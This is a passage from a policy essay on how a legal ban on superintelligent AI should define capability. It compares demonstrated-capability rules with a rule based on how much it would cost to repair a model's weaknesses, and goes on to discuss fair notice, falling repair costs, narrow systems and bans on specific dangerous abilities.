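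Developers would also have some control over the figure, because they could argue about whether failed training runs, salaries and the purchase price of chips belong in the total. A company close to the limit would want a low total.

An outsider's budget is the natural choice for a rule about publishing weights. Wallace and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker with more than a million dollars of computing. If a model stays on a company's own servers, outsiders can only write prompts, build scaffolds or buy whatever fine-tuning service the company sells, so the same weights could be legal behind an interface and illegal to publish. That is reasonable for a rule about release but not for a ban on development, because the company itself can privately spend $5 million on removing a weakness. Once one well-funded group of outsiders has repaired a weakness and posted the result, everyone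 else gets it for almost nothing, so the limit should reflect the richest plausible outsider rather than a typical one.

A fixed sum, reviewed annually, seems easiest to defend for a ban on building superintelligence. It should cover data and wages as well as computing, since O'Brien and colleagues thought getting good data was the main obstacle to restoring what they had filtered out.

### What the reachable rule would achieve

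The main argument for the reachable rule is that it removes the reward for keeping a weakness. Under the demonstrated rule, the developer of the cheap-fix version complies by not spending $5 million, which is a cheap way to comply if the model is worth billions in the other nine domains. Under the reachable rule, the developer gains nothing by leaving the repair undone. To make the model legal, it has to create a weakness that costs more than $10 million to remove, which probably means planning for it before pre-training or selling a truly worse product.

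In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a lawyer compares a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) with tax law. Multinational companies use legal structures to avoid tax up to the point where it would become evasion, and the lawyer guesses that they get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. The lawyer expects AI companies' legal departments to treat a ban the same way, though the post doesn't discuss models that someone could easily modify.

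The reachable rule would move the line that those legal departments study, but a developer could still aim for the three-gap version and its $12 million price, much as Nvidia designed chips around each new export threshold. That would be an improvement on the demonstrated rule, because anyone who wanted the full model would have to find $12 million. Most criminals would struggle to raise that much, though a government or a rival laboratory could easily afford it.

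Another argument for counting reachable capability is that two models are about equally dangerous if an afternoon's work would let them do the same things, even if only one can do them now. OpenAI reasoned in much this way when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before publishing its weights. Scher and colleagues extend this reasoning to the whole field. They want to restrict research into algorithms as well as large training runs, because better software could otherwise keep making models more capable.

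Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects to banning systems for what they could do. Someone who agrees might prefer to punish only the person who repairs the weakness. The lawyer on LessWrong answers a similar objection by pointing to laws that already apply before any harm occurs. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in, and American export-control law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier's intention. The lawyer argues that a ban on AI that might cause human extinction must also apply beforehand, because "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it".

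The analogy is good but not perfect. Poor security is a fact about a company today, while a repair that nobody has made seems hypothetical. The cost of the repair is also a fact about the model today, but it is much harder for an inspector to observe.

### Would it become a limit on computing power?

If most missing abilities are easy to add, whether a model is legal would depend mainly on how much general ability it gained in pre-training, which depends heavily on computing power. Officials would spend months testing models to learn roughly what they could have learned by counting chips. The lawyer on LessWrong dislikes limits on computing power and warns that policymakers will choose them by default because they are easy to measure.

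The broader complaint is that such a ban would cover too much. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, finds a lot to like in the proposal but says it "clearly goes too far". He objects to making a ban permanent and unilateral, not to the clause about easy modification, and can see a case for a temporary pause, even one lasting years. Schlangen thinks the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories already have, whereas Tom's Guide says it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both could be right, since most chatbots are much weaker than the best models.

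The best reply is that the reachable rule would cover today's strong models only if someone could bring them above human level in every domain for less than *B*. Nobody has shown a cheap way to give a model human-like long-term memory, so these models would stay legal for now under any list of domains that includes memory. If somebody found one, many models might become illegal within weeks. Supporters of a ban would welcome that, because each of those models could then be made superintelligent for only $10 million.

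A fixed limit on computing power may also be too strict at first and too loose later, because computing power is an imperfect measure of ability. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so the limit would ban new models of either size, though neither model is close to surpassing people at everything. They chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They also expect models trained at that limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time a treaty takes effect.

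The reply addresses the objection that the rule is too broad, but not the objection that it is hard to administer. If the two rules banned nearly the same models, a government would have little reason to adopt the more complicated one.

### A model that becomes illegal without changing

The costly-fix version was legal when its developer finished it. If repair costs halve every year and the limit stays at $10 million, it becomes illegal in the fifth year, even if nobody changes the weights. The Sanders–Casar bill, as Schlangen describes it, prohibits possessing certain systems as well as building them, and according to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. If a rule that counts reachable capability had those provisions, a company could commit a crime by leaving an old model in its archive. If the model were open-weight, thousands of people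 who had downloaded it and forgotten about it could also be committing a crime.

A defender of the rule can answer that the danger has increased even though the model hasn't changed. Governments already change the legal status of existing products when they add a drug to the list of controlled substances, which makes a pharmacy's ordinary stock illegal to sell without special authorization. An AI law could judge the developer by the repairs that were possible when it released the model, and respond to later discoveries with orders about the model instead of prosecutions. According to Tom's Guide, the proposed department could order a potentially dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

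Such orders work only while the company still controls the weights. Before a developer publishes them, the law would have to allow for years of falling costs. One way is to raise the limit in advance:

*limit for public release* = *b* × 2^(*T* / *h*)

Here *b* is what an outsider could spend today, *h* is the number of years repair costs take to halve, and *T* is the number of years the law is meant to protect people. If an outsider has $1 million, costs halve every year and the legislature wants five years of protection, the limit is $32 million. The cheap-fix and three-gap versions would then be illegal to publish, and the costly-fix version would be legal. Nobody knows the value of *h*, but a legislature using the formula would at least have to write down its guess. A single discovery could also cut the cost of a repair far more than a steady trend would suggest.

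### Fair notice

People are entitled to know in advance what the criminal law forbids, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to make that clear. This objection to counting reachable capability is especially strong here for two reasons. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. And the easiest way to fix a model's weakness may be another company's trade secret, in which case even good lawyers could not tell the developer whether the ban covers the model.

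The LessWrong lawyer also wants precision, but to stop companies from exploiting vague words. The post quotes TsviBT, another writer on the forum, who asks whether fuzzy definitions are a problem when "the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". The lawyer answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence.

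TsviBT's question has some support in gun law, where the word "readily" has remained despite decades of complaints that it is vague. A legislature could also be much clearer by stating *B* in dollars, listing repairs that always count and offering advance rulings.

The Sanders–Casar bill's recklessness standard also helps, since a developer who tested a model honestly and had no reason to suspect an easy repair has not been reckless. The lawyer considers strict liability, meaning liability without fault, essential, but it would remove this protection. Combined with the reachable rule, it could expose a developer to punishment for a repair that nobody had invented when the model was built. The lawyer is thinking of abilities that a system demonstrably has, such as copying itself or seizing resources, and strict liability is much easier to defend for those. For abilities that somebody could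 add, the law should probably require at least recklessness for a prison sentence.

### Proving that no repair exists

The reachable rule depends on whether "some set *S*" exists. Finding a working repair proves that it does, but a failed search can't fully prove that it doesn't, so no developer could prove that its model is legal.

The fairest reply is to put the burden of proof on the government, so that a model is legal until someone demonstrates a repair within the limit. Nobody then has to prove that no such repair exists. But some dangerous models will stay legal because nobody has found the repair yet. A regulator could reduce that risk by paying outsiders who find repairs, as software companies pay people who report security flaws. It could also require each developer to fund an independent repair attempt with a budget of *B*. If a capable team spent $10 million trying to repair the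 costly-fix version and failed, the model's developer would have a good defence against a charge of recklessness.

This makes the rule fair to developers but less reassuring to anyone worried about the models themselves, because the government would learn of the cheapest repairs only if the people who discovered them chose to report them.

### Narrow systems

The reachable rule could ban specialised AI whose makers never tried to build anything like superintelligence, because the modifications in *S* can include attaching other software. Suppose an excellent image model fails nine domains out of ten, and adding those nine would cost far more than $10 million. Suppose also that somebody has published a free language model that passes every domain except vision, and that joining the two models costs $100,000. The combination passes all ten domains. Both models are then illegal under the formal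 rule, because each can reach the threshold by adding the other.

A legislature could avoid this by applying the reachable rule only to models that already pass a minimum number of domains, say seven of the ten. The language model would then be illegal, but the image model would not. A company might respond by splitting one powerful system into parts that each pass five domains. The law would therefore also have to treat parts designed to work together as a single system, as the Supreme Court in effect did with the gun kit.

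A minimum seems better than making developers apply for an exemption, as MIRI's draft treaty does for large specialised models. Applications make sense when the law counts only computing power, because inspectors can't tell from a chip count what a model is for. Under a law that counts abilities, inspectors would already have the scores needed to apply the minimum.

### Alternatives

Legislators have other ways to deal with weaknesses that a developer keeps. The table applies each rule to the invented example, assuming that the three versions have no abilities above the thresholds except those already described.

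| Rule | Cheap-fix version | Costly-fix version | Three-gap version | What officials must establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | Legal | Legal | Legal | Test scores |
| Reachable capability, $10 million | Illegal | Legal | Legal | The cheapest repair |
| Intent-based anti-circumvention clause | Illegal if kept to escape the ban | Illegal if kept to escape the ban | Illegal if kept to escape the ban | The developer's motive |
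| Safety margin | Illegal only if the weak score is near the threshold | Illegal only if the weak score is near the threshold | Illegal only if all three weak scores are near the threshold | Test scores |
| Ignoring the weakest domains ("most domains") | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Test scores |
| Rebuttable presumption from eight domains | Illegal | Legal if the developer's evidence is good enough | Legal | The quality of the developer's evidence |
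| Test fixed at the release date | Illegal if the repair was possible then | Legal, even if repairs get cheaper | Legal, even if repairs get cheaper | The repairs possible on that date |
| Credit only for durable weaknesses | Illegal | Legal | Illegal | Resistance to repair, domain by domain |

An anti-circumvention clause based on intent gives developers fair notice, because they know their own motives. Used alone, though, it would miss accidental weaknesses, and it could punish the developer of the costly-fix version, even though a sensible ban should encourage lasting weaknesses like that one. The clause would work better as an addition to the reachable rule. For example, the law could double the effort limit for a developer who kept a weakness on purpose, which would make a deliberate three-gap version illegal.

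A safety margin, which METR recommends for tests of dangerous abilities, lowers every threshold by a set amount. If a ban's threshold is 100 and the margin is 10, a score of 93 counts as reaching the threshold. This helps with a model that falls just short, but not with the forgetful model. The reachable rule instead measures the gap by the cost in dollars of closing it, which can be small even when the gap in points is large. Rathi and Radford's models, for example, were far behind in medicine but cheap to repair.

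A rule that ignores the weakest domains is much simpler, and it is close to what American legislators have proposed. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition and the later Sanders–Casar one both refer to "most" domains. If "most" means six out of ten, all three versions of the invented model are illegal, and nobody has to estimate the price of a repair. A developer would need five weak domains to escape the ban, and few customers would pay much for such a model. Easy modification would still matter for a model that surpassed humans in five domains and could cheaply gain a sixth, but companies would have less reason to build one. However, the rule would also ban models with serious, lasting weaknesses, including some that might make a model much safer. It would also take effect well before any model surpassed people at everything, which supporters of a ban may regard as an advantage.

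A rebuttable presumption lets officials assume something unless the developer shows otherwise. A model that passed eight of ten domains might be presumed to be within reach of all ten, and the developer could rebut this with evidence that an independent team had spent $10 million on repairs and failed. This puts the cost of looking for repairs on the company that has the weights and the engineers. The regulator should choose the team, since a developer would be tempted to hire a bad one. In the United States, prosecutors have to prove every element of a crime, so a presumption belongs in a licensing system rather than a criminal statute. The Sanders–Casar bill would be a natural place for a presumption because it would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times.

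A test fixed at the release date counts only the repairs that were possible when the developer released the model. It gives companies certainty, but it rewards those that release a model shortly before a new technique makes it easy to repair. The law would also have to count the developer's unpublished methods, or a laboratory could release a model while keeping a $2 million repair secret.

Under a rule that credits only durable weaknesses, officials would treat every weakness as already repaired unless the developer shows that removing it would cost more than *B*. The three-gap version would become illegal, because none of its $4 million weaknesses would earn credit. Laboratories would also gain a commercial reason to study lasting removal of capabilities, which so far interests mainly researchers who worry about weapons. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method is an encouraging start, though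 only on small models. A developer should get no credit if it keeps a full version too, as Shilov and colleagues' method allows. The test must also include scaffolds and supplied documents.

### Banning particular dangerous abilities

A legislature could prohibit specific abilities instead of listing domains. The LessWrong lawyer favours this approach and suggests, only as examples, autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception. The precursor list in the Sanders–Casar bill works the same way.

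A British bill takes a broader approach. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, concerns AI that can seriously damage national security. The damage must come from a capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A model that could do this would be illegal even if it had no long-term memory. But inspectors can hardly test for such an ability directly, and the definition resembles the kind that the LessWrong lawyer rejects, because it describes the disaster instead of the features that lead to it. The bill also provides for monitoring and curbing precursors, which may matter more in practice. Pinsent Masons notes that bills introduced in this way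 very rarely become law.

The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, which sets limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. These limits are also a good precedent for the reachable rule, because they are based on what an owner could build. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms because it is roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, after allowing for losses during production. Inspectors can use such limits because physicists know how much material a bomb needs, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

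Limiting the rule to dangerous abilities would make that ignorance easier to live with. A model would be illegal if, for any one listed ability *j*, there is some set *S* for which:

*c*(*S*) ≤ *B*, and *s*ⱼ(*M* + *S*) ≥ *t*ⱼ

This rule differs from the reachable rule only in replacing "every domain" with "any one listed ability". A developer can escape an all-domains ban with one durable weakness in any domain. Under this rule, the developer would have to make every listed ability hard to restore, and a weakness in anything else would not help. Evaluation would also be more manageable, since evaluators could try to restore one skill at a time.

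Whoever writes a list of dangerous abilities might leave one out, or might not foresee that a model could be dangerous because it combines several ordinary ones. An all-domains ban would at least cover the most general systems without anyone having to predict what they would do. A law could contain both rules, with the list covering dangerous models that are weak in some domain and the rule counting reachable capability covering general models whose dangers nobody had foreseen.
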